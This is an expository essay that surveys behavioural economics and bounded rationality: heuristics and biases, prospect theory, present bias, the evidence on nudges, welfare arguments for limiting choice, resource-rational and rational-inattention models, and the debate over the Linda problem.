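Dhami and Sunstein distinguish two research programmes that respond to this evidence. Researchers in the incremental programme replace one assumption of the Bayesian approach at a time and keep the rest. Those in the "big push" programme start from procedural rationality, Simon's term for choosing by a sensible procedure. He contrasted it with substantive rationality, choosing the option that best serves one's goals. Someone who rents the first acceptable flat may be procedurally rational even if a better one was available.

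According to Winter, economists mostly follow the incremental programme and psychologists the big push, and the two groups have little contact. He thinks bringing them together may be the book's greatest achievement.

The boundary is less clear than the names suggest. Alejandro Hortal (2023), who reviewed the book for *Behavioural Public Policy*, reports that it places Simon, Gigerenzer and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the big push. Winter says the big push abandons the Bayesian model as a benchmark. Yet Tversky and Kahneman measured biases as departures from perfect rationality, a standard that Simon rejected. Hortal faults the book for not discussing this disagreement.

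The choice of programme affects what an observer can infer about preferences. An incremental model still contains a utility function and a few extra parameters that the observer can try to estimate. A procedural model may contain only aspiration levels and a search order, with no utility function to recover.

### Representativeness, availability and anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described three heuristics that people use to judge probabilities and quantities. One is representativeness, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, recorded more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of these students, 53 expected about the same number at both. The small hospital would have more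 such days, about 15% of the total compared with 7% at the large one, because small samples vary more.

The economist Matthew Rabin's work answers Gigerenzer and Brighton's complaint that this label is too vague to predict anything about runs. His *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (2002) assumes that people treat random events as draws from an urn without replacement. If a woman pictures a fair coin as an urn holding five balls marked heads and five marked tails, then after one head, four of the remaining nine balls are heads. She therefore puts the chance of another head at about 44% and expects the run to end.

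She reasons differently about a basketball player whose skill she does not know. Suppose he is equally likely to be a 50% or a 70% shooter, and he scores three times in a row. If the shots are independent, the odds are 2.7 to 1 that he is the better shooter. With ten balls in each urn, she puts the odds at 3.5 to 1, because she underestimates how often a 50% shooter scores three in a row. Once she imagines the urn full again, she slightly overestimates the chance that he scores next time. Rabin's model therefore predicts that people expect runs to end when they know the underlying rate, and infer too much from runs when they do not.

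People who use availability judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Of these people, 105 judged most of the letters to be more common in first place, although all five are more common in third place. Words are easier to recall by their first letter. Suppose there are 100 words with K first and 200 with K third, and a person can recall a fifth of the first group but only a twentieth of the second. She then recalls 20 words with K first and 10 with K third, and wrongly concludes that K is more common in first place.

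A person who anchors starts from some number and adjusts it too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune for participants, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. A 55-point difference in the anchor moved the estimate by 20 points, as if people averaged the anchor, weighted 36%, with their own estimate of about 34, weighted 64%. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

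Anchors can also affect how much people offer to pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for goods. Students whose digits were in the top fifth bid about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth bid about $16. If these bids measured preferences, the first group valued the keyboard more than three times as much as the second. Later experiments on prices have often found much weaker anchoring, so the size of this gap is a poor guide to bids in general.

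### The taxi problem

Tversky and Kahneman also devised a problem in which people have to combine background statistics with a witness's evidence. A taxi hits someone at night and drives away. In that city 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that in such conditions he identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue?

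Bayes' rule gives

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

Out of 100 taxis, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 blue ones, but he would also call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. So only 12 of the 29 taxis he calls blue are actually blue. The most common answer, 80%, is the witness's reliability and ignores how few taxis are blue.

David Grether proposed a way to measure this neglect in 1980. In a simple form of his model, a person raises the prior odds to a power a before combining them with the evidence:

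odds after evidence = (prior odds)^a × strength of evidence

Here the prior odds are 15 to 85. The strength of the evidence is 80/20 = 4, because the witness is four times as likely to say "blue" when the taxi is blue as when it is green.

| Weight on the prior odds (a) | Probability that the taxi was blue |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 41% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 0 | 80% |

The weight people give the prior varies between versions of the problem. In another version, the city has equal numbers of green and blue taxis, but green ones cause 85% of the accidents. The median answer fell to about 60%, which implies a weight of about 0.57. People seem to pay more attention to a statistic when they can see it as a cause. Grether's formula measures their neglect of the prior in each version but does not explain why the neglect differs. Gigerenzer disputes whether such answers reveal a defect in reasoning.

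Mistaken beliefs can look like unusual preferences. Suppose a woman pays £60 for a bet that returns £100 if the taxi was blue. An observer who assumes she puts the probability at 41% will conclude that she enjoys gambling. But if she actually puts it at 80%, she may be quite cautious and still find the bet attractive.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) changes the clause about risk. People in this theory judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and they distort probabilities. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave the theory the form that most researchers now use. Its value function is

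v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses

An amount therefore weighs 2.25 times as much as a loss than as a gain, a difference that economists call loss aversion. The weighting function replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, using the median results from 25 graduate students. At 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 5.5%, and a 99% chance gets 91%.

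Suppose such a person can take a coin flip that wins her £110 or loses her £100. The gain is worth 62.6 and has a weight of 0.42, while the loss is worth −129.5 and has a weight of 0.45. The weighted total is about −32, so she refuses. She would accept only if the prize were at least about £274.

The expected-utility model can also explain why she refuses, but the explanation has an implausible implication for larger bets. Rabin proved in 2000 that someone who maximises expected utility and turns down this flip at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing £1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so if refusing small bets is common, something other than the declining value of each extra pound must explain it. Loss aversion is one candidate.

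Decision weights explain why one person may both buy lottery tickets and insure her bicycle. The table shows the certain sum she would value as much as each gamble.

| Gamble | Average result | Equivalent certain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of winning £1,000 | +£10 | +£37 |
| 99% chance of winning £1,000 | +£990 | +£900 |
| 1% chance of losing £1,000 | −£10 | −£26 |
| 99% chance of losing £1,000 | −£990 | −£938 |

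She would pay up to £37 for the lottery ticket and £26 for insurance against the unlikely loss, though each is worth £10 on average. An observer who saw only the ticket would think she liked risk, and one who saw only the insurance would think she disliked it.

The reference point can depend on the wording of the options. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain result. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose the certain result.

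The experiment shows that wording can change choices. Manski and Sheshinski (2023) point out in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* that the experiment does not show how much harm the change does. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average loses nothing by picking either. Manski and Sheshinski argue that behavioural economists have done much more to document departures from rationality than to measure how much harm those departures do.

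### Present bias

David Laibson changed the clause about time in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). He multiplied the utility of everything after today by an extra factor β, which has nothing to do with the β in the Boltzmann model:

U = u(today) + β·[δ·u(in one period) + δ²·u(in two periods) + …]

When β is below 1, the person has present bias, an extra preference for rewards that come now. Suppose β is 0.7, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and utility equals pounds. Offered £100 today or £110 in a week, she compares 100 with 77 and takes the £100. Offered £100 in 52 weeks or £110 in 53, she compares 70 with 77 and chooses the £110. A year later, when the £100 is available immediately, she will want to switch to it. An exponential discounter would make the same choice both times.

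Present bias can also make people postpone things they want to do. Suppose the effort of joining a pension plan lowers the woman's utility by 50 units, and membership then adds one unit a day. If she waits until tomorrow, the effort counts as only 35 today, so she gains 15 and gives up one day's benefit, worth 0.7. She therefore decides to join tomorrow. If she does not foresee that she will reason the same way the next day, she may never join, even though she would rather join today than not at all.

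This helps to explain why the default matters when employees can choose whether to join a pension plan. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically but let them opt out. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change. If most of the earlier employees who stayed out had done so because they preferred the cash, automatic enrolment should have had little effect. The gap does not prove present bias, since some employees may not have noticed the plan, and others may have treated the default as advice.

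Direct estimates of β are mostly closer to 1 than 0.7. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) estimated it at about 0.97 for choices about money and 0.90 for choices about when to do tedious work. Even at 0.90, the woman in the example would put off joining, because she would gain 5 units by waiting and lose 0.9.

### Respect for informed and unbiased choices

Dhami and Sunstein draw on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows a government to coerce someone only to prevent harm to others. They propose that policymakers respect a choice that mainly affects the chooser, provided she is informed and unbiased. If she lacks relevant information, or a bias has affected her choice, policymakers may have reason to intervene.

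Dhami and Sunstein favour a form of means paternalism, which accepts a person's goals and helps her reach them. Ends paternalism tries to change the goals themselves. Suppose a driver wants the car that is cheapest to own but looks only at the purchase price. A label showing the yearly fuel cost would be means paternalism, because it helps her get what she wants. A campaign to persuade her to care less about money would be ends paternalism.

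The distinction is harder to apply to someone with present bias. The woman who puts off joining a pension plan wants to save more next year and spend more today. A policymaker who enrols her helps her reach the first goal at the expense of the second. He can describe this as a means to her own ends only if he has already decided that her impatience is an error and not one of her preferences. The standard of an unbiased choice therefore depends on a judgment about what counts as bias.

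The harm principle has unclear limits too. Hortal observes that people who drive polluting cars contribute to climate change, and that Americans who consume a lot of sugary drinks or go without health insurance may raise everyone's premiums. If all of these count as harm to others, few choices concern only the chooser. He thinks the book spends too little time on such cases.

### Nudges, boosts and their evidence

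Means paternalists often use nudges, which change how people encounter their options without removing any option or changing its cost much. Examples include automatic enrolment and putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call the underlying philosophy libertarian paternalism. Researchers in Gigerenzer's tradition often prefer boosts, which teach people skills they can use themselves, such as showing doctors how to turn percentages into counts, as with the 100 taxis.

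Dhami and Sunstein see nudges and education as complements. A government can enrol employees automatically and also teach them how compound interest works. Dhami and colleagues argued in 2019 that some objections to nudges, drawn from psychological work on useful heuristics, rested on "serious misunderstandings".

Hortal mainly objects that the book says too little about environments. A bias can come from using a good rule in the wrong setting as well as from a flaw in a person's thinking. A shopper who trusts familiar brands, for example, may do well until companies start using advertising to make their brands familiar. A nudge does alter her surroundings, but a policymaker who blames her reasoning may adjust the supermarket shelves when he should regulate the advertising. In *Escaping Paternalism*, a review of the book of that name, Dold (2023) calls policies that locate the problem in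 individual choice "i-frame" policies, using Nick Chater and George Loewenstein's term. Hortal adds that governments looking for savings may choose cheap nudges over education or regulation that would work better.

Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person in the nudged group would do more of the desired behaviour than about 67% of the comparison group. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

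Maximilian Maier and five colleagues reanalysed the data later that year. They averaged over several models of how publication bias might have arisen, and the estimated effect fell to 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would put the average nudged person ahead of only about 52% of the comparison group. Results varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is near zero. Hortal would have liked Dhami and Sunstein to discuss these papers, though the reanalysis came out in the same month as their book.

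Trials by government teams avoid much of the problem, because researchers can obtain all the results, published or not. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) collected 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two large American nudge units. Most tested letters, emails and similar messages. The nudges raised the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small academic samples made worse. A gain of 1.4 points may still be worthwhile if a letter costs almost nothing.

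Defaults have larger immediate effects, but some of these fade. James Choi and colleagues (2024) followed nine American pension plans and took account of employees who opted out of later increases, changed jobs or withdrew their savings. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Studies that count how many people join a plan can therefore overstate how much they end up saving.

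### When does limiting choice help?

A policy can change behaviour and still leave people worse off. In *When Do Nudges Increase Welfare?* (2025), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues tested health labels on sugary drinks and fuel-economy labels on cars. On average, both moved buyers in the intended direction. But in the researchers' model the labels could still reduce welfare, because they did not most strongly affect the people making the largest mistakes.

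Manski and Sheshinski study the related question of when a planner should restrict people's options. They do not evaluate nudges, and their working paper, revised in January 2026, has not been through peer review. Their starting point is a formula for the average welfare a population loses through imperfect choices:

loss = average over people of Σ (utility of her best option − utility of option i) × P(she chooses i)

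The planner has to know both how often people choose badly and how much they lose when they do, because a frequent mistake may do little harm if the options are nearly equally good, and a rare one may do a great deal.

Suppose a government could require everyone to join pension plan A, or let people choose between A and B. A person gets 10 units of utility from the plan that suits her, and usually 4 from the other. Half the population choose correctly, and the rest pick at random.

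| Population | Welfare if everyone must take A | Welfare under free choice |
|---|---|---|
| A suits 60%, B suits 40% | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| A suits 95%, B suits 5% | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| A suits 95%, B suits 5%, who get −50 from A | 7.0 | 7.8 |

The error rate is the same in every row, but the better policy changes twice. Manski and Sheshinski also prove that if choices are unrelated to preferences, the best mandate is at least as good as free choice.

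More accurate choosers do not always need more options. Manski and Sheshinski imagine shops at points 0.5, 1 and 1.6 on a line, with customers living at −0.5, 1 and 2. Each customer loses utility equal to the square of the distance to the shop she visits, and chooses by the Boltzmann model. When choices are almost random (β = 0.1), it is best to open only the middle shop. At β = 0.5 or 2, it is best to open only the outer two, and at β = 3, all three. At the intermediate values, the middle shop is better closed because the two outer customers would sometimes choose it by mistake and lose a lot of utility, while the customer beside it loses little by going elsewhere. The β values the paper gives for these switches do not follow from the shop and customer positions, but recalculating them supports the same conclusion.

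A large error of judgment can also be harmless. One American guideline recommends routine breast-cancer surveillance for women whose five-year risk is below 1.7%, and more aggressive care above that. A doctor who estimates a 5% risk as 20% still recommends the right care. If he estimates a 1.6% risk as 1.8%, he recommends the wrong care, but the patient loses little because her risk is close to the threshold. Psychologists have often found that statistical formulas predict better than clinicians, even when the clinicians have extra information. Manski and Sheshinski reply that this finding is not enough to justify making doctors follow guidelines, since most of the studies did not measure how errors affected patients' welfare.

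A planner rarely has the information these calculations need. Suppose the planner knows only that each of two treatments works for half of patients. If they work for opposite halves, free choice could cure anywhere from no patients, if all choose wrongly, to all of them, if all choose correctly. Observing choices may not help much, because people who misjudge their own utilities reveal only what they mistakenly think is best.

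Manski and Sheshinski conclude that economists should treat the planner as boundedly rational too. One rule they suggest is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best policy. Suppose the planner in the pension example knows whom each plan suits but not how many people choose correctly. In the first population, free choice yields between 7 and 10, so he could lose at most 0.6 by allowing it and 2.4 by requiring plan A, and he should let people choose. In the second population, he could lose 2.7 by allowing free choice but only 0.3 by requiring plan A, so he should require it.

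## Resource rationality: heuristics as a good use of limited thinking

Dhami and Sunstein compare people's choices with a standard that leaves out the effort needed to meet it. A third group of researchers includes that effort in the standard. On their view, called resource rationality, minds use the procedure that best balances decision quality against the effort of thinking. The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020) gave the main statement of the theory in *Resource-rational analysis*, and Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026) followed it with a book, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*.

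### Bounded optimality

The idea came from artificial intelligence. In the 1980s and 1990s, Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and others studied how to program machines that have limited hardware and must act in real time. They called a program bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. A chess program with three minutes per move may do best to examine a few promising lines, because a program that needs a week to find the perfect move will lose on time.

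Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) were among those who applied this standard to people. In Lieder and Griffiths's version, the best heuristic for a situation is the one that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of running the heuristic

Resource rationality looks for the best heuristic among those a human brain can carry out. It counts against each heuristic the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. The theory therefore predicts that people will use a simple heuristic when further computation would add little information relative to the time and attention it requires (*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, 2026).

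This resembles Stigler's optimisation under constraints, which counts the resources used to collect information, such as by visiting another shop. Lieder and Griffiths also count the resources used to think about information the shopper already has.

### A hotel for the night

Suppose a woman is booking a hotel from a long list on a website. All the details are on the screen, but she has to think about each hotel to work out how much she would like it. Each hotel is worth between 0 and 100 units to her, with every value equally likely. The table shows how many units she gets on average from four procedures, after a deduction for the thinking each one requires.

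| Procedure | Value of hotel | Hotels considered | Net value if each costs 0 | Net value if each costs 2 | Net value if each costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare ten and take the best | 90.9 | 10 | 90.9 | 70.9 | 10.9 |
| Take the first worth at least 80 | 90 | 5 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Take the first worth at least 60 | 80 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Book the first without thinking | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

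Comparing ten hotels is the best of the four strategies only when thinking carries no penalty. With a penalty of 2, she does better to satisfice with an aspiration level of 80, and with a penalty of 8, she should lower that level to 60.

These are the best aspiration levels for the two costs. If her level is s, the next hotel has a (100 − s)/100 chance of exceeding it, and when it does, it exceeds it by (100 − s)/2 on average. Considering one more hotel therefore gains her (100 − s)²/200 on average, and she should set s so that this equals the cost. Once the cost reaches 12.5, she may as well book the first hotel on the list.

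An observer can calculate her aspiration level instead of guessing it if he knows the cost of considering each hotel and the range of the hotels' values to her, but he seldom knows either. If the hotels were worth only 0 to 25 units to her and each cost 0.5 to consider, she would again hold out for the top fifth. A low aspiration level may mean that she finds thinking burdensome, or that she does not much mind which hotel she gets. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes resource-rational analysis as putting the cost of thinking into the agent's utility function. An observer who recovers that function still has to work out which part of it reflects her preference among hotels and which part reflects the cost of deciding.

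### Anchoring as a decision to stop

Tversky and Kahneman found that a number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates, and they treated the effect as a bias. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman offered another explanation in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (2012). They assume a person starts at the anchor and considers small changes one at a time. As *Pause before action* (2025) describes the model, the person is more likely to accept a change if the new value is more probable than the old one. Each step takes time, and later steps tend to gain less than earlier ones, so it can be rational to stop adjusting early.

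Suppose she loses 10 points for every minute of error, her anchor is on average 20 minutes from the truth, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The first step saves her 40 points, the second 32 and the third about 26. If each step takes time worth 30 points, she should take two, which cover 36% of the distance. If that time is worth only 10 points, she should take seven and cover 79%. If it is worth 30 points but she loses 20 points for every minute of error, she should take five and cover 67%. She does not know how far off she is on any one question, so she uses the same number of steps for all of them, and her error grows in proportion to the distance between anchor and truth.

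Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust more when the penalty for errors is higher and less when the penalty for time is higher. Online participants predicted when a commuter would board a bus, given the timetable, the time he reached the stop and ten earlier departures. They lost either nothing or 30 points for each second they took, and either nothing or 10 points for each unit of error. Each participant faced all four combinations.

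In the first experiment, the researchers gave no anchor and estimated one from the pattern of answers. In the second, they supplied an anchor by asking whether the man would leave before or after a given time. They excluded people who misunderstood the task or gave incomplete data, which left 24 participants in the first experiment and 43 in the second. The table shows how far people moved from the anchor towards the correct time.

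| Condition | Own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Every comparison goes in the predicted direction. The effect on supplied anchors is notable because Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying for accuracy made no difference.

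The percentages are harder to interpret. The departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have predicted less extreme times than those that occurred, and the researchers' method would have counted this as too little adjustment. When participants lost points only for taking time, they could earn the most by clicking immediately, yet their answers were still slightly related to the correct ones. They may have wanted to be right, or have learned something at a glance. The experiments used only two levels of each penalty, so they cannot show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

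Other evidence is mixed. An earlier study found that mentally depleted people adjusted less, as the theory would predict if depletion makes thinking take more effort. But in *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, grogginess after waking in the night did not increase the anchoring bias. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from an anchor in one direction. This result is a bigger problem for the older view that people move steadily away from the anchor than for Lieder's model, in which small changes can go either way.

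### Rational inattention

The economist Christopher Sims applied similar reasoning to attention in 2003. In his theory of rational inattention, a person can learn anything about her options, but each unit of information takes up some of her limited attention. She therefore attends only to information that is likely to improve her choice. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of consumers who don't become more frugal as their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free.

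In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out what such a person would choose. If λ is the price of a unit of information, the probability that she takes option a is

P(a) = p(a)·exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ p(b)·exp(u(b)/λ)

Here p(a) is how often she chooses option a across all the situations she faces, and P(a) is how likely she is to choose it in today's situation. The formula follows from maximising her average utility minus λ times the average of ln(P(a)/p(a)), which measures how far she departs from her usual behaviour. At the maximum, ln(P(a)/p(a)) equals u(a)/λ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

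If she chooses all the options equally often overall, the p terms cancel and leave the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, her choices reflect her habits as well as today's utilities. A default can influence her choices in the same way as a habit if she expects it to suit her on most occasions.

Suppose a woman's canteen serves a regular dish and a daily special. On four days in five she would enjoy the regular dish more, by 2 units, and on the fifth she would enjoy the special more, also by 2. She has to read the menu carefully to find out which kind of day it is. If λ is 1, the formula gives these results:

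| Kind of day | Share of days | How often she takes the regular dish |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dish better by 2 | 80% | 98% |
| Special better by 2 | 20% | 53% |
| All days | 100% | 89% |

Even on days when the special is better, she takes the regular dish slightly more often than not. An observer who used the Boltzmann model with β = 1 on those days alone would conclude that she liked the regular dish better by 0.13 units, when she would actually enjoy the special more by 2. He could correct the mistake if he knew how often she chose each dish overall, because those odds, 89 to 11, account for the whole difference. Halving the effort she needs to get each unit of information would also help him, since she would then take the regular dish on only 7% of those days.

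If the special were better on only one day in ten, she would do best to order the regular dish every day without looking. The observer could then watch her choices indefinitely without learning that she would have preferred the special on some days.

Some evidence fits this theory. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, 99 people chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. Under time pressure they repeated past choices more often and paid less attention to how much each option was worth. The theory would predict this if time pressure makes information harder to process, but other theories of habit would too.

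Rational inattention can also explain how a new option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which the Boltzmann model rules out. A new dish may prompt a rationally inattentive person to start reading the menu and discover that an old dish is better than she thought. However, in Sims's theory, equal amounts of information take equal effort to process, whereas people often ignore some facts completely. Xavier Gabaix's 2014 sparse max model allows for this. In his model, a person attends to the few variables that matter most and assumes default values for the rest.

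### Who does the optimising?

Todd and Gigerenzer object that optimisation under constraints makes a person's task harder. Lieder and Griffiths reply that she never has to solve the optimisation problem herself. Evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it already, and she only has to carry out the resulting heuristic. The woman booking a hotel can use an aspiration level without knowing the formula for it.

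She still has to choose a heuristic for each situation, which also takes effort. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that a serious version of the theory must assume that people trade effort against quality optimally. Lieder and Griffiths answer that finding the ideal trade-off is even harder than finding the ideal decision. A resource-rational mind would therefore use rules of thumb to choose its heuristics, and would sometimes think too much or too little. They conclude that isolated mistakes cannot refute the theory, because it concerns average performance over all the situations a person might face. This reply makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, unless researchers also specify how people choose their heuristics.

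Models of rational inattention have a related gap. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes between models that take a limit as given and derive the best response to it, and research on what a computational procedure can do. It places Sims, Matějka and McKay in the first group. Their formula describes the best choices for a given penalty on processing information, but not how a mind could arrive at them.

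*Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) raises another objection, taken from Gigerenzer, that under uncertainty there may be no well-defined optimum to approximate. Lieder and Griffiths allow for limited knowledge by defining the best heuristic relative to the information a mind has gained from experience and evolution. But to apply their definition, a researcher still has to assign probabilities to the environments a person might be in, which Gigerenzer thinks is often impossible.

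The two sides otherwise agree on much, and Lieder and Griffiths call their view a non-standard version of ecological rationality. But the two sides emphasize different reasons for ignoring information. In the hotel example, a person should ignore information only because thinking takes time and effort, but Gigerenzer and Brighton's less-is-more effects arise even when thinking takes neither.

### Can the theory be wrong?

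A researcher who can choose the costs freely can make almost any behaviour look optimal. If the woman accepts the first hotel worth at least 90, her choice is optimal at a cost of 0.5, and if she accepts the first worth at least 70, it is optimal at a cost of 4.5. Every aspiration level from 50 to 100 is optimal at some cost, so the researcher cannot conclude from the level alone that she is resource-rational.

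Lieder and Griffiths accept that identifying the limits on people's thinking is a bottleneck, because poor performance can come from a poor strategy, limited resources or both. They answer that researchers must support any assumed limit with independent evidence or test it. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues object that the theory helps researchers choose between models that assume the same limits, but cannot settle disagreements about what the limits are. Lieder and Griffiths also describe optimality as a working assumption for finding models of the mind, and say that even its successes would show only that it is useful, not that it is true.

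A researcher can test the theory by estimating the cost of thinking in one setting and using it to predict behavior in another. Suppose the woman's aspiration level of 80 implies a cost of 2. If her employer then sends her to a city where hotels are worth between 0 and 200 to her, and thinking about each takes the same effort, she should raise her level to about 172. If she raises it only to 160, the cost would have to be 4, and the researcher would need independent evidence that thinking about each hotel took more effort than before.

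Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends this kind of test by analogy with astronomy. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's law of gravity and inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune. He argues that a gap between ideal and actual behaviour can similarly be evidence of a hidden cost of thinking, provided that including the cost also improves predictions in other cases.

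His main example is how people sort things into categories, such as stinging and harmless insects. An ideal reasoner would consider every possible grouping of the insects seen so far, which soon becomes impossible. Adam Sanborn and colleagues studied programs that keep only a limited number of randomly selected groupings, called particles. A program with 100 particles came close to the ideal, but one with a single particle matched people best. Like people, it was influenced by the order of the examples.

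In 2014 Thomas Icard ran simulations to see whether using a single particle was also the best use of limited resources. When computing carried no penalty, ten particles did better than fewer. But a second particle helped so little that it would be worth using only if the penalty for the extra computing were less than 1 to 2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. If people are resource-rational and use one particle, their penalty for a second must be at least that large. Fleig-Goldstein says that using this figure to improve predictions elsewhere is still a challenge for future research.

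Researchers have found behaviour that departs from the theory's predictions. In some laboratory tasks, people watch a cloud of moving dots and earn points for correctly judging whether more are going left or right. They can answer whenever they like, but waiting improves accuracy and leaves time for fewer judgments. In 2006, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated how much evidence people should gather to earn the most points per second. People gather more than that, although psychologists have often accused them of deciding too quickly. A researcher could explain the delay by adding a dislike of mistakes to people's utility function, but would then need to find the same dislike in another task.

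## Do people use simple heuristics, and by what standard are they errors?

According to all three accounts, people use heuristics, but the accounts differ on when the result counts as an error. Psychologists have argued about this mostly using the example of a fictional woman called Linda.

### Linda the bank teller

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the second.

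People who judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller break the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this judgment to representativeness: Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most supposed errors of this kind do not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky defended their work in 1996, and Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied with two objections to their norm. The first is that, according to some statisticians, probability theory applies only to repeated events and so not to a single fact about Linda. The second is that people have to interpret a question before they can answer it. "Probable" can mean "plausible",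 and people who see "Linda is a bank teller" beside the longer option may think it means that she is not a feminist.

Gigerenzer cites studies in which 20 to 50% of participants seem to have drawn that inference, and another 10 to 20% seem to have read "and" as "if she is a bank teller, then she is a feminist". Together these make up at most 70% of participants, so the remaining errors need another explanation, such as the ambiguity of "probable".

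Tversky and Kahneman had tried to avoid that ambiguity by asking students to bet. An experimenter would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and a student would win $25 if the sequence she had picked appeared in the rolls. One option was RGRRR and another was GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so whenever the longer one appears, the shorter one does too. Yet 65% of the students playing for real money picked the longer one, presumably because its extra green makes it look more like the die. A student who wants the $25 has no reason to prefer a smaller chance of getting it, so these students chose badly by their own standard, whatever one thinks about the probability of single events.

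### Counting women instead of judging Linda

In the frequency version, the experimenter asks how many of 100 or 200 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. When the same person answers both questions, the error rate drops to 20% or less by Gigerenzer's count. Marshall and Meins (2026) give 22% for Klaus Fiedler's 1988 experiment in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*.

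Both camps accept the drop but explain it differently. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people who see both questions notice that one group contains the other. So they asked each person only one of the questions, and the average estimate for "bank tellers and active feminists" was again higher than for "bank tellers". Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". When he asked students in Munich about "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the effect disappeared.

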